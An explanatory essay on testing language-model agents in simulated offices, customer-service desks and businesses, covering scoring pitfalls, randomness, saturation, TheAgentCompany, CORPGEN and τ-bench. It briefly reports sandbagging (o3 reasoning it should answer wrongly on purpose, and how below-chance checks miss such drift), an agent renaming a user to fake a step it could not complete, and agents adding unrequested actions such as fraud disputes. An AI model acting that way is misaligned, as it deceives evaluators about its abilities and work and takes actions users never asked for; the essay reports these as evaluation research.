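# Simulated workplaces and businesses as tests of what language-model agents cannot yet do

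## What a simulated workplace can show about an agent's abilities

A simulated workplace is software that imitates a company, shop or market, in which researchers put an AI system to work and record what it does. These systems are language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text in reply to text. With access to a computer's tools, they can also answer customers, file accounts or order stock. Researchers have built simulated software firms, service desks, retailers and vending-machine businesses to test how well they do this. A simulation is easier to study than a real office because researchers can reset it to the same starting point, run it a hundred times and look up exactly what happened in its database, without risking real money.

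Many of these researchers want to know what AI cannot yet do. Most of their tests produce a number, such as the share of tasks completed or the final bank balance, and inferring a missing ability from that number requires care.

### One expense claim, from instruction to score

Suppose an employee of a simulated firm returns from a trip with a hotel bill for two nights at $190 a night, and the language model is asked to reimburse the employee under the company's travel policy. The model must read the bill, find the policy among the firm's documents, identify the policy's cap of $150 a night for hotels, enter a claim for $300 in the accounting system, and send the claim to the right manager.

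On its own, the model only produces text. The *harness*, which many researchers call a scaffold, is the software that turns that text into action. It gives the model an opening prompt and a list of tools (search the files, open a document, write to the accounting system). It then carries out each tool call and returns the result to the model, repeating this loop until the model indicates that the job is finished or hits a limit on steps, time or money. It also manages any memory the model has of earlier steps. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools, step by step, to work towards a goal. The *environment* is everything the agent acts in, which here means the files, the accounting system, the travel policy and a simulated manager, often played by a second language model.

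One complete attempt is a *run*. When it ends, a *grader*, which may be a program, a language model or a person, decides whether it succeeded. For the expense claim, a few lines of code can check the accounting database for a claim with the right name, amount and manager. For a written report, the grader more often uses a *rubric*, a list of separate criteria. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns against confusing the state of the environment with the agent's own account of it. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

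Suppose now that the database holds a claim for $380. The agent has ignored the cap, and the grader records a failure.

### Capability gaps and other reasons for failing

The failure most obviously suggests that the agent cannot apply a written policy to a hotel bill. That would be a *capability gap*, meaning that the agent lacks an ability the task needs, even with a fair task, adequate tools and a real attempt. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, gives a similar account, in which a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they do not assume that models have intentions. Their running example is a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin still has this skill in dim light, though he will make more mistakes, so failure in poor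 conditions does not prove inability. Success can also mislead, because Kevin may have memorised the labels on these particular vases, or the forgeries may happen to be shabby ones.

Harding and Sharadin treat the harness (the prompts, tools and other software around a model) as part of the test conditions. A workplace test, however, scores the model and its harness together. The agent being tested can therefore lack an ability because its harness is bad, even if the model has that ability. A claim about what "AI" cannot do should specify whether it is about the model or the whole agent.

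The agent could have failed the expense-claim task for several reasons other than a missing ability. The task itself may be faulty. Perhaps the environment contains two versions of the travel policy, and the agent had no reason to prefer the one that the official answer was based on. Such faults are common. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the records of 13 models on the airline part of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the policy that the agent had to follow. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is more likely broken than too hard if a frontier model fails it in every one of many runs. The tasks with the lowest pass rates are therefore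 the most suspect, although they also look the most interesting to anyone who wants a test of hard tasks.

A faulty grader does similar damage. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. Among other faults, the grader had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after a researcher fixed the faults and moved the model to a less constrained harness. Kirgis and colleagues put the effect of over-strict grading at 17%, so a good deal of the rise came from the new harness and the other repairs.

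Faults in a harness's tools can also hold an agent back. If the tool that opens documents cuts them off after the first page, and the hotel cap is on the second, the agent will miss the cap however good it is at applying policies. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and others in which adding a missing tool raised performance by over 10%. Researchers call the effort put into prompts, tools and computing budget to get a model's best performance *elicitation*. A score from a test with little elicitation is better read as a lower limit on the agent's ability.

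Chance also affects an agent's score. A language model picks its words partly at random, so two runs of the same agent can diverge early and end far apart. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on business software of the kind real firms use, describes one model that scored 0.000 on an office task in one run and 0.679 in another, from an identical starting state. Averaging over many tasks reduces the problem but does not remove it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a standard set of 500 programming tasks. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which pass through the tasks they looked at, and the variation persisted with the model's randomness setting at zero. An announced improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise. Their models were open-weight, with average scores between about 16%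 and 64%, and the strongest was also the most consistent from run to run, so the exact spread may not hold for today's best agents.

When an agent attempts a task several times, evaluators must choose how to summarize the results. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. An agent that files an expense claim correctly in two out of five runs clearly has some ability to do the task. Whether its failures count as a gap depends on how reliable the work has to be.

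Finally, the model may have been able to act and chosen not to. It may refuse a task it considers improper, and most graders score a refusal as a failure. Sandbagging is more troubling. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines it as the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues quote a case in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer incorrectly on purpose. The classic check on multiple-choice tests is to look for scores well below chance, since a test-taker must know the right answers to avoid them that often. But *Below-Chance Blindness* reports that small models told to do badly drift towards particular answer positions rather than avoiding the right answers, so the check misses them. The check also can't be used on a task such as filing an expense claim,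 which has no chance-level score.

### Present performance and the frontier

Even with sound tasks and graders, somebody has to decide which tasks go into the test, and here two reasonable aims pull apart.

One aim is to measure how well agents do the work that people do today. A score of 88% means that an agent could do about 88% of an office's tasks only if the test is a fair sample of that office's work, with routine and unusual claims in the same proportions. Harding and Sharadin call this match between test and use ecological validity, and it is hard to achieve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that most benchmarks (standard tests with fixed tasks and scoring) consist of narrow pieces of work such as fixing a bug or writing a report, whereas jobs are messier and more open-ended.

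The other aim is to find the limits of agents' abilities. This requires tasks near or beyond what current models can do, and it hardly matters how often those tasks come up in an office.

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, distinguished task-oriented evaluation, which rates a system on the tasks it is designed to solve, from ability-oriented evaluation, which tries to characterise the abilities behind its results. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, illustrates the difference with one tester who reports the percentage of mazes a system solved and another who reports the largest maze it can reliably solve. Adding a hundred tiny mazes to the test would raise the first figure but leave the second unchanged. Ability-oriented evaluation also supports forecasts. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes to rate the demands of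 each task, infer a model's ability levels, and combine the two to predict its results on new tasks. As Burden admits, the tester needs a good understanding of what makes a task hard, which is much easier for mazes than for office work.

One set of tasks can rarely both measure how much of an office's work an agent can do and detect progress on the hardest tasks. Suppose 80% of an office's tasks are routine, and an agent completes 98% of them. Another 15% are harder, and it completes 60% of those. The last 5% are very hard, and it completes 5% of those. Its score on a representative sample is about 88%. If a new agent completes 25% of the very hard tasks and is otherwise the same, the score rises by one point, which a test of ordinary size cannot detect. If the researchers remove the routine tasks, the same improvement raises the score by five points. But the original agent then scores 46%,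 which doesn't measure how much of the office's work it could take over. Choosing tasks because particular models failed them also biases the comparison against those models.

Anthropic recommends that developers keep two sets of tests. "Capability" tests start with a low pass rate, while "regression" tests should stay near 100% so that any drop signals that something has broken. Tasks move from the first set to the second as agents master them.

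### How much one task reveals

Item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around educational testing, puts the same point in a formula. In its simplest version each agent has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty b, and the probability that the agent solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

When ability, θ, equals difficulty, the agent's chance of passing, p, is 50%. As ability grows, p rises along an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The slope at any point is p(1−p), and so is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. Statisticians define the information a result gives about θ as the slope squared divided by the variance, so it is also p(1−p). It peaks at 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time and is about 0.05 for a task it solves 5% or 95% of the time.

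The table gives figures for a test of 150 equally difficult tasks. The standard error of a score is the typical size of its chance variation. For n tasks, it is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the probability of success on each task.

| Chance of solving each task | Information per task | Standard error of the score | Standard error of ability θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 4.1 points | 0.16 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 3.7 points | 0.18 |
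| 15% or 85% | 0.13 | 2.9 points | 0.23 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.05 | 1.8 points | 0.37 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 0.8 points | 0.82 |

The third column shows that scores vary less by chance on very easy and very hard tests, but on those tests even a large change in ability barely moves the score. The last column shows the net effect. A tester would need about 790 tasks at a 95% success rate to measure ability as precisely as 150 tasks at 50%. Even at 50%, the best case, the precision is modest. With a standard error of 4 points, two agents scoring near 50% have to differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, if their scores are treated as independent. Comparing the agents task by task can detect somewhat smaller differences.

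Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, applied the formula to reduce the cost of testing agents, which was roughly $40,000 for one public leaderboard that covered nine benchmarks with a single run per agent. Ndzomga proposed running new agents only on tasks that earlier agents had solved between 30% and 70% of the time. On the benchmarks with enough such tasks, this cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and mostly kept the agents in the same order. The rank correlation with the full test, where 1 means an identical order, averaged 0.91, compared with 0.82 for a random selection of the same size. Using only the hardest tasks gave a correlation of only 0.64, because tasks that every agent fails can't be used to rank them.

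The shortcut has limits for both aims. The reduced test predicted agents' rankings much better than their absolute scores, especially for agents with unfamiliar harnesses, so an employer cannot use it to learn what share of the work an agent can do. It also requires results from five to ten agents on the full set of tasks before it can be used. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, only four of 65 tasks fell in the middle band, and a sudden jump in ability can move all the chosen tasks out of that band.

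A frontier test cannot distinguish between today's agents if they all fail every task. But agents that solve a sound task 5% of the time now may solve it half the time next year, so some very hard tasks are worth keeping in reserve, provided somebody has checked that they can be solved.

### Headroom and saturation

*Headroom* is the distance between the best current score and the best attainable one, which is often below 100%. If a tenth of the tasks have wrong official answers, an agent that does everything right will score about 90%, so a score near 90% leaves almost no headroom. A test has reached *saturation* when top scores are too close together to tell models apart. Large gains in ability can then go unnoticed. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code-review company, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's short coding tests did not measure the model's improvements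 on longer work.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found that 29 showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, then converted this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top scores converge. Saturation is high when the index is at least 0.7, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

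The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the study measures saturation. Its standard-error formula uses √n instead of the number of tasks, n, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. For a test of 150 tasks with scores near 50%, that choice widens the gap that still counts as high saturation from about 3 points to about 12. When Akhtar and colleagues used n instead, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% kept the same label. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish a test that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck at a low level, which the study calls stagnation.

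Older benchmarks and those with small test sets were more often saturated, although the size effect is partly arithmetic because the saturation index includes test-set size. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation can be welcome, since if the test was valid, it may mean that models have mastered the task. That would please an office manager with a representative test, but a researcher looking for gaps would have to build a new one, and that need arises quickly. According to Epoch AI, even the best-known measure of performance on long tasks has saturated. This is the time horizon from the evaluation group METR, which expresses ability as the length of task that agents can complete.

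A test may still reveal differences between agents after the best models can pass it. Two agents can both file an expense claim correctly, while one goes straight to the policy and the other searches twenty wrong folders first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether such differences predict performance on harder tasks, using past model releases. For each half-year of new models, the researchers counted a question as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it. They gave a language-model judge only the new models' correct solutions to these questions. The judge compared them in pairs with solutions by older models of known ability, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict each new model's ability on the harder questions.

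For 16 recent models, the judge's predictions had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used scores alone. That baseline is easy to beat when models are improving fast, because it assigns every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, which is then too low. The improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where models act through tools, and not in mathematics or science. When the researchers repeated the test for ten earlier periods, the judge failed to beat the baseline in four of them.

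The worst failure came in early 2025 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In mathematics, the judge underestimated the ability of all five by 2 to 3 units, and hiding the reasoning text only about halved the squared error. A method calibrated on earlier models thus failed when a new kind of model arrived, which is when a good estimate would have been most useful. Nobody has yet tested the method on office work such as filing expense claims.

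## TheAgentCompany: a simulated software firm with colleagues to ask

TheAgentCompany is a simulated software start-up in which an agent does office work and can ask colleagues for information missing from its instructions. Xu, Song and colleagues, most of them from Carnegie Mellon University, presented the first version in *The Agent Company* in December 2024. They wanted to know which everyday tasks agents could speed up or take over.

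The firm runs on four open-source programs that researchers can install and reset. GitLab holds the code and technical notes, ownCloud holds documents and spreadsheets, Plane tracks projects, and RocketChat carries messages between staff. The agent has its own computer with a browser, a code editor and a command line.

The staff list names 17 colleagues, including a finance director and a human resources manager. A language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) plays each one from a written profile. Other tests simulate customers the same way. In one task the agent must arrange a meeting between two engineers. It messages both, learns that one is free on Wednesday and Thursday and the other only on Thursday, and proposes Thursday at 10:30.

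The team started with O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and looked for occupations with many workers and high pay. They dropped those that need physical labour, such as nursing, and chose to simulate a software firm because it employs several of the remaining kinds of worker. Twenty people then spent about 3,000 hours writing 175 tasks, drawing on the database, their own experience and suggestions from language models. The tasks are realistic but not a representative sample of work. Software development accounts for 69 of them, and creative or vaguely defined work is absent because programs have to grade most of the results. Xu and colleagues warn against using the scores to predict whether a whole job will disappear.

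### Scoring by checkpoints

Each task has several *checkpoints*, milestones each worth a fixed number of points. Most graders are short programs that inspect the files, websites and messages the agent leaves behind, or the record of its actions. A language model with a rubric grades less structured results, such as reports.

One example in the paper is about a sprint, a short period for which a software team plans a fixed set of work. The agent must tidy up the unfinished work and report on the sprint.

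| Checkpoint | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Move unfinished items to the next sprint in Plane | 2 | 2 |
| Notify the people responsible on RocketChat | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the code from GitLab and measure how much of it the automated tests cover | 2 | 1 |
| Write a summary report and share it on ownCloud | 2 | 0 |
| Revise the report after the project manager's comments | 1 | 0 |
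| Total | 8 | 4 |

The agent copied the code but failed to run the measurement, and completed nothing after that. Its score follows from the formula

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × C,

where C is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Four points out of eight therefore give 0.25. Seven out of eight would give only 0.44, while all eight give 1, so the last point is worth more than the other seven together. This is easy to misread. Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company*, a partial re-implementation in a public library of AI tests, has a footnote suggesting that a published score of 0.44 for seven points out of eight may be an error. It is exactly what the formula produces.

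Partial credit can separate agents with the same pass-or-fail score. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of work on Mac computers, two weak agents each completed 1.4% of tasks, but one scored 12.9% on checkpoints and the other 8.9%. Partial credit can also be misleading. Some of the test's checkpoints reward an agent for leaving existing files undamaged, so an agent that completed no tasks still earned a few points.

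A high checkpoint score can also overstate the quality of the finished product. *DeliverBench* (2026) scored seven agent systems on the separate stages of 11 professional projects and on the final deliverables. Claude Opus 5 averaged 79.8 out of 100 on the stages and 65.0 on the deliverables. On a financial investigation of a company, it averaged 88.4 on the stages, but its final package scored 54.6. The final score matters more to an employer who needs the finished work. TheAgentCompany withholds half the credit until the task is complete, which is a reasonable, if crude, way to account for this.

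### From 24% to 40%

In the first version of the paper, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It completed 24.0% of the tasks and scored 34.4% with partial credit, taking about 29 steps and costing $6.34 per task. The next best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, completed 11.4%. A later version, from 2025, added Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 30.3% and scored 39.3% with partial credit. It ran in a newer release of the same harness, OpenHands, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone.

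The formula implies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned about 45% of all points and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 48%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better by finishing more tasks, since both models earned only about a quarter of the points on the tasks they failed.

Results differed widely between kinds of work.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Completed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 69 | 21 (30%) | 26 (38%) |
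| Human resources | 29 | 7 (24%) | 10 (34%) |
| Project management | 28 | 10 (36%) | 11 (39%) |
| Administration | 15 | 0 (0%) | 2 (13%) |
| Data science | 14 | 2 (14%) | 2 (14%) |
| Finance | 12 | 1 (8%) | 1 (8%) |
| Other | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) |
| All | 175 | 42 (24%) | 53 (30%) |

Many people would find the administrative tasks easier than the programming. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on coding, which has plenty of public training data and well-known tests, while companies keep their administrative and financial records private. That may be right, but the smaller groups contain so few tasks that one more success would change their percentages a lot.

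An agent's success may depend as much on the software it had to use as on the profession the task came from. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 41% of the tasks that involved Plane, 34% of those with GitLab and 29% of those with RocketChat, but only 13% of those with ownCloud. Many tasks involve more than one program. It completed 42% of the 105 tasks that did not involve ownCloud. Xu and colleagues read the RocketChat results as a sign that agents communicate poorly, but the evidence is thin, since 29% is almost the same as the agent's overall rate.

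Scores have risen since. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (Soni, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 33.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 with a harness that could view web pages as images. The newest published scores on the full set appear to be those in *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, October 2025). On lightly adapted versions of the 175 tasks, GPT-5 completed 40.0% with a browser, and Claude Opus 4.1 completed 48.0% when the researchers gave it the right tools for each task. The best score with a browser rose by 16 points in ten months. These results include no models from 2026, and current agents may do much better. Harbor, a framework for running agent tests, still distributes 174 of the tasks.

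Nobody has measured how well people do on these tasks. Members of the team completed every task to make sure it was possible but recorded no human scores, partly because some tasks take several hours.

### Missing ability or awkward interface

Xu and colleagues describe several agent failures that would be unlikely in a human employee. They give examples but don't report how often each failure occurred.

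The best-known failure involves a pop-up in which ownCloud sometimes invites the user to install its mobile app. A person would click the "x" in the corner, but agents got stuck. Much of the problem came from the harness, which, as Soni and colleagues explain, gave the model a text description of each web page and left out the visual layout. The failure shows that these agents browsed badly, but it is poor evidence about whether the underlying models could do the office work once the pop-up was closed.

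Esfandiarpoor and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They replaced the browser with tools that operate the firm's programs through commands such as "send a message" or "merge this code". In one condition the agent had to search a catalogue of more than 18,000 tools, and in another it received a short list of tools sufficient for the task. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

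| Model | Browser | Searches for tools | Receives the right tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.0% | 42.3% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.9% | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4% | 39.4% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 24.6% | 22.9% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.0% | 27.4% | 36.0% |
| o3 | 22.9% | 37.1% | 40.6% |

Claude Opus 4.1 completes a third fewer tasks when it has to use a browser than it does in the last column. Its browser score alone would also place it well below GPT-5, although the two are within chance variation of each other when both have the right tools. But a list of the right tools is a hint about how to solve the task, so the middle column is the fairer comparison, and there the gain is smaller for most models. Even with the hint, every model failed more than half of the tasks, so the browser cannot be the only cause.

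One task told the agent to write its answers to a file called "answer.docx". The agent failed because it wrote plain text into the file, which does not produce a valid Word document. Xu and colleagues call this a lack of common sense. The harness's file editor handled only plain text, which made the mistake easy to make, but the agent could have used Python to create a Word document. Agents in Esfandiarpoor and colleagues' tests often used Python to edit spreadsheets and presentations. The agent in this task neither noticed that the file name called for a Word document nor opened the finished file to check it.

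The clearest candidate for a missing ability is acting on a colleague's advice. An agent asked a simulated engineer called Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex recommended Chen Xinyi, but the agent declared the task finished without contacting her. It had just used the same chat program to reach Alex, so no pop-up or file format was preventing it. Alex also wrongly described Chen Xinyi as a member of the frontend team, when the firm's staff list has her as the human resources manager. Nothing suggests that this error caused the agent to stop, but a simulated colleague who invents facts could easily spoil a task that depends on accurate answers.

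In another run, an agent could not find the person it needed on RocketChat, so it gave a different user that person's name. This took some skill with the software, but the agent was faking a step it could not complete. A grader that checked only for a message to a user with the right name would have rewarded it.

Some failures result from faulty grading. Inspect Evals, which re-implemented ten of the tasks, reports that many of the original graders have problems. One rejects correct numerical answers over small formatting differences, one penalises agents for not meeting requirements that the task never stated, and one marks answers to questions about a research paper very strictly. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored zero on all three tasks. This fits Anthropic's rule of thumb that a task is probably broken if good agents always fail it.

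Better tools also exposed failures that look more like real gaps in the agents' abilities. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues added seven difficult tasks on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, such as repairing a broken web application. No model completed more than one, though seven tasks are too few for a precise score. The agents tended to assume the most common cause of a fault, often a problem with access permissions, and apply the usual fix without checking that the application worked afterwards. They rarely tried another approach if the first failed. In the simpler start-up, the same agents often did check their work.

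Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also examined tasks that GPT-4.1 completed when given the right tools but failed when it had to search for them. In half of these failures, it found the correct tools but didn't follow all of its instructions. For example, it deleted only some of the code repositories when asked to delete all of them. They suspect that the longer record of searches and results made the model worse at following instructions.

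### Many tasks in one session

If extra material in an agent's working record does this much harm, a normal working day should be even harder. TheAgentCompany cannot test that, because each task begins in a reset environment. An agent never has to look for a document it misfiled a week earlier, choose between two urgent requests, or draw on what it has learned about who answers messages quickly. Some later environments build the company first and derive the tasks from it.

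In *CORPGEN*, Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft gave agents many tasks at once. They combined 46 office tasks from OSWorld, an existing test of computer use, into a single session of several hours. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes the intended setting as a five-hour session of interdependent tasks, and the experiments had a six-hour limit.

The researchers identify four weaknesses. An agent's *context*, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time, fills up with the details of unfinished tasks. The agent also mixes up information from different tasks, so one working on a sales report and an engineering report may update the wrong spreadsheet. Tasks also depend on each other, as when a report requires an analysis that requires a colleague's data. Finally, the agent must keep deciding which task to work on next, and may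 put its effort into that instead of the tasks themselves.

As the load rose from 12 tasks to 46, the completion rate of OpenAI's computer-use agent fell from 16.7% to 8.7%. The rate for a version of the same agent with an added planning layer fell from 25.0% to 14.1%, and the rate for Microsoft's UFO2 fell from 8.3% to 4.3%. The drop from 16.7% to 8.7% applies only to the OpenAI agent without the planning layer, although Microsoft attributes it to all three systems in the study.

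These percentages are based on very few tasks. OpenAI's agent completed two of 12 tasks at the lightest load and four of 46 at the heaviest. The standard error of the first score is about 11 points, which is larger than the decline. All three systems declined, which is some evidence of a real effect, but two of them are variants of one agent. The six-hour time limit could also explain the decline, since it allows half an hour per task at the lightest load and less than eight minutes at the heaviest.

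CORPGEN is a harness meant to fix the four weaknesses. It breaks long-term goals into daily plans, hands complex operations to helper agents with separate contexts, stores important facts outside the main context and summarises the rest. It also saves records of successful work and shows them to the agent during similar tasks. With all 46 tasks, it raised the completion rate of OpenAI's agent from 8.7% to 16.3% and that of UFO2 from 4.3% to 8.7%.

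Microsoft's headline figure is larger, an improvement from 4.3% to 15.2%, or about 3.5 times. It comes from a separate experiment that added CORPGEN's parts to UFO2 one by one, with the tasks grouped by application. UFO2 alone completed two tasks, adding planning and memory raised this to four, and adding the saved examples raised it to seven. But in another comparison with the same grouping, UFO2 alone completed five tasks and CORPGEN again completed seven. The baseline's score therefore differed by three tasks between experiments, as much as the gain that Jaye and colleagues credit to the saved examples, which they call the most valuable part.

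The four weaknesses are plausible, and the researchers saw contexts overflow and early errors spread to later tasks, but the completion rates don't show how much each weakness contributed. OSWorld's tasks are independent of one another, so combining them in one session does little to test whether an agent can handle work that depends on other work. None of the experiments gave the agents the same 46 tasks one at a time, which would have shown how many they could complete separately.

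## τ-bench: customer service tested by repeated trials

τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") is a simulated customer-service desk. The agent talks to a customer, looks things up in a company's database and changes orders or bookings, all while following a written policy. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released the test in June 2024 with 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. A company that gives an agent thousands of similar requests needs it to get them right nearly every time, so Sierra's researchers ran each task repeatedly and measured how often an agent passed every run.

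### One customer's request

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions for a language model that plays a retail customer called Ivan Hernandez. Ivan wants to know when an order will arrive. If it has not shipped, he wants to remove the air purifier. If that is impossible, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. Under general rules, the model must reveal information only when the agent asks for it and must never invent facts.

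The company's policy requires the agent to identify customers by email address, or by name and postcode. Ivan doesn't remember his email address, so the agent has to ask for his name and postcode. Suppose it then finds that the order has not shipped and that Ivan paid by credit card. The policy lets the agent change the address, payment method or product options of such an order, but not remove one item. The agent may cancel the whole order, but must refund the credit card. It should therefore refuse both requests and leave the database unchanged.

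After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. On some tasks it also checks that the agent's messages contain a required piece of information. The policy requires the agent to get an explicit "yes" from the customer before it changes anything, but an agent that skips this step still passes if the change itself is right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which used τ-bench in its experiments, therefore overstates what the program checks when it calls this a rigorous check of whether the agent understood the task and took the right steps.

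### Passing once and passing every time

Pass@k (at least one success in k runs) and pass^k (all k successful) both follow from p, the agent's probability of passing a task in any one run:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and

pass^k = p^k.

Evaluators calculate these for each task and average them over all tasks. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can often test several attempts and keep one that works. A customer usually has only one conversation with the agent, so pass^k is more useful for customer service. The table compares three imaginary agents with the same average score.

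| Agent | Average score | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every task 90% of the time | 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| Always passes half the tasks, and passes the other half 80% of the time | 90% | over 99.9% | 58% |
| Always passes 90% of the tasks and never passes the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first agent can do every task, but none reliably. The last agent is perfectly consistent, so the tasks it never passes may reveal a missing ability or a fault in the test. The average score alone is not enough to calculate pass^8. Raising an average of 90% to the eighth power gives 43%, which is correct only if every task is equally hard for the agent, and too low otherwise.

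Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent passes three out of four runs. The four runs can be paired in six ways. Three of the six pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. All six contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%.

In the first results, from 2024, the best agent, which used GPT-4o, passed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail was below 25%.

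### Customers who can act

In the original test, the customer could only talk. In June 2025, Barres and colleagues released a second version, τ²-bench, which added a telephone company whose customers can also use tools. In one task, customer John Smith's phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is dislodged. The agent can see John's account but cannot operate his phone. It has to ask him to check the settings, turn off airplane mode and, when that fails to restore the signal, remove and reinsert the SIM card. The grader then checks whether the simulated phone is connected.

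A program builds these tasks by combining small faults, each of which comes with code to create it, repair it and check the repair. This produces 2,285 tasks, of which the test uses 114. The program confirms that the listed repairs solve each task and that the problem persists until every repair is done.

GPT-4.1 passed 34% of the telecom tasks, compared with 74% in retail and 56% in airline. OpenAI's o4-mini passed 42% in telecom and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. To find out why, the researchers removed the customer, gave the agent a written summary of the problem and let it operate the phone itself. GPT-4.1's score rose by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. Barres and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of guiding a customer. That probably explains most of it, but the summary also told the agent what would count as a solution, which may have helped. The agents still did badly on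 tasks that needed many steps when they controlled the phone, so guiding the customer was not the only difficulty.

The simulated customer can also make mistakes. Reviewers read 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both customer and agent. The customer made errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail and 16% of telecom, and these errors made the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6%. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rates to the design, in which a simulated phone with a definite state leaves the customer less to make up. The drop in overall errors is convincing, but errors that made the task impossible fell from six of 50 conversations in retail to three of 50 in telecom, which could be chance.

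Errors by the simulated customer lower pass^k especially sharply. If the customer ruins 12% of conversations at random, a perfect agent scores 88% on single trials, but its pass^8 is only 36%. Some of the inconsistency in early results may therefore have come from the customer rather than the agent. Newer models probably simulate customers better, but pass^k still measures the reliability of the agent and the customer together.

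### Bank documents, phone calls and agents that build agents

The third version, from March 2026, added a bank and spoken conversations. The bank's rules are spread over 698 documents, and some of the agent's tools are mentioned only in them, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*. To handle a disputed payment, an agent may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that the average task draws on about 19 documents and needs between nine and ten tool calls.

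At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the banking tasks. Even when researchers gave agents the necessary documents, the best score was about 40%, so finding the information was only part of the problem. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% without that help, and pass^4 rose from 9.3% to 20.6%. If an agent passed a randomly chosen task once, its chance of also passing the next three runs was about 36% for GPT-5.2 and 55% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also searched less than half as often as GPT-5.2, with more precise queries. Sierra reports that weaker agents tended to search once at the start and did not search again when the customer brought up something new. Many models also completed the right steps and then added others that nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed only a new card.

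In the voice test, the agent has to cope with accents, background noise and interruptions. At launch, voice agents passed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. Text models passed about 54% without extended reasoning and 85% with it. A single misheard letter in a name or email address could stop the agent from identifying the customer, which made every later step fail. Barres reported that by May 2026 voice agents had closed most of the gap to text models without extended reasoning.

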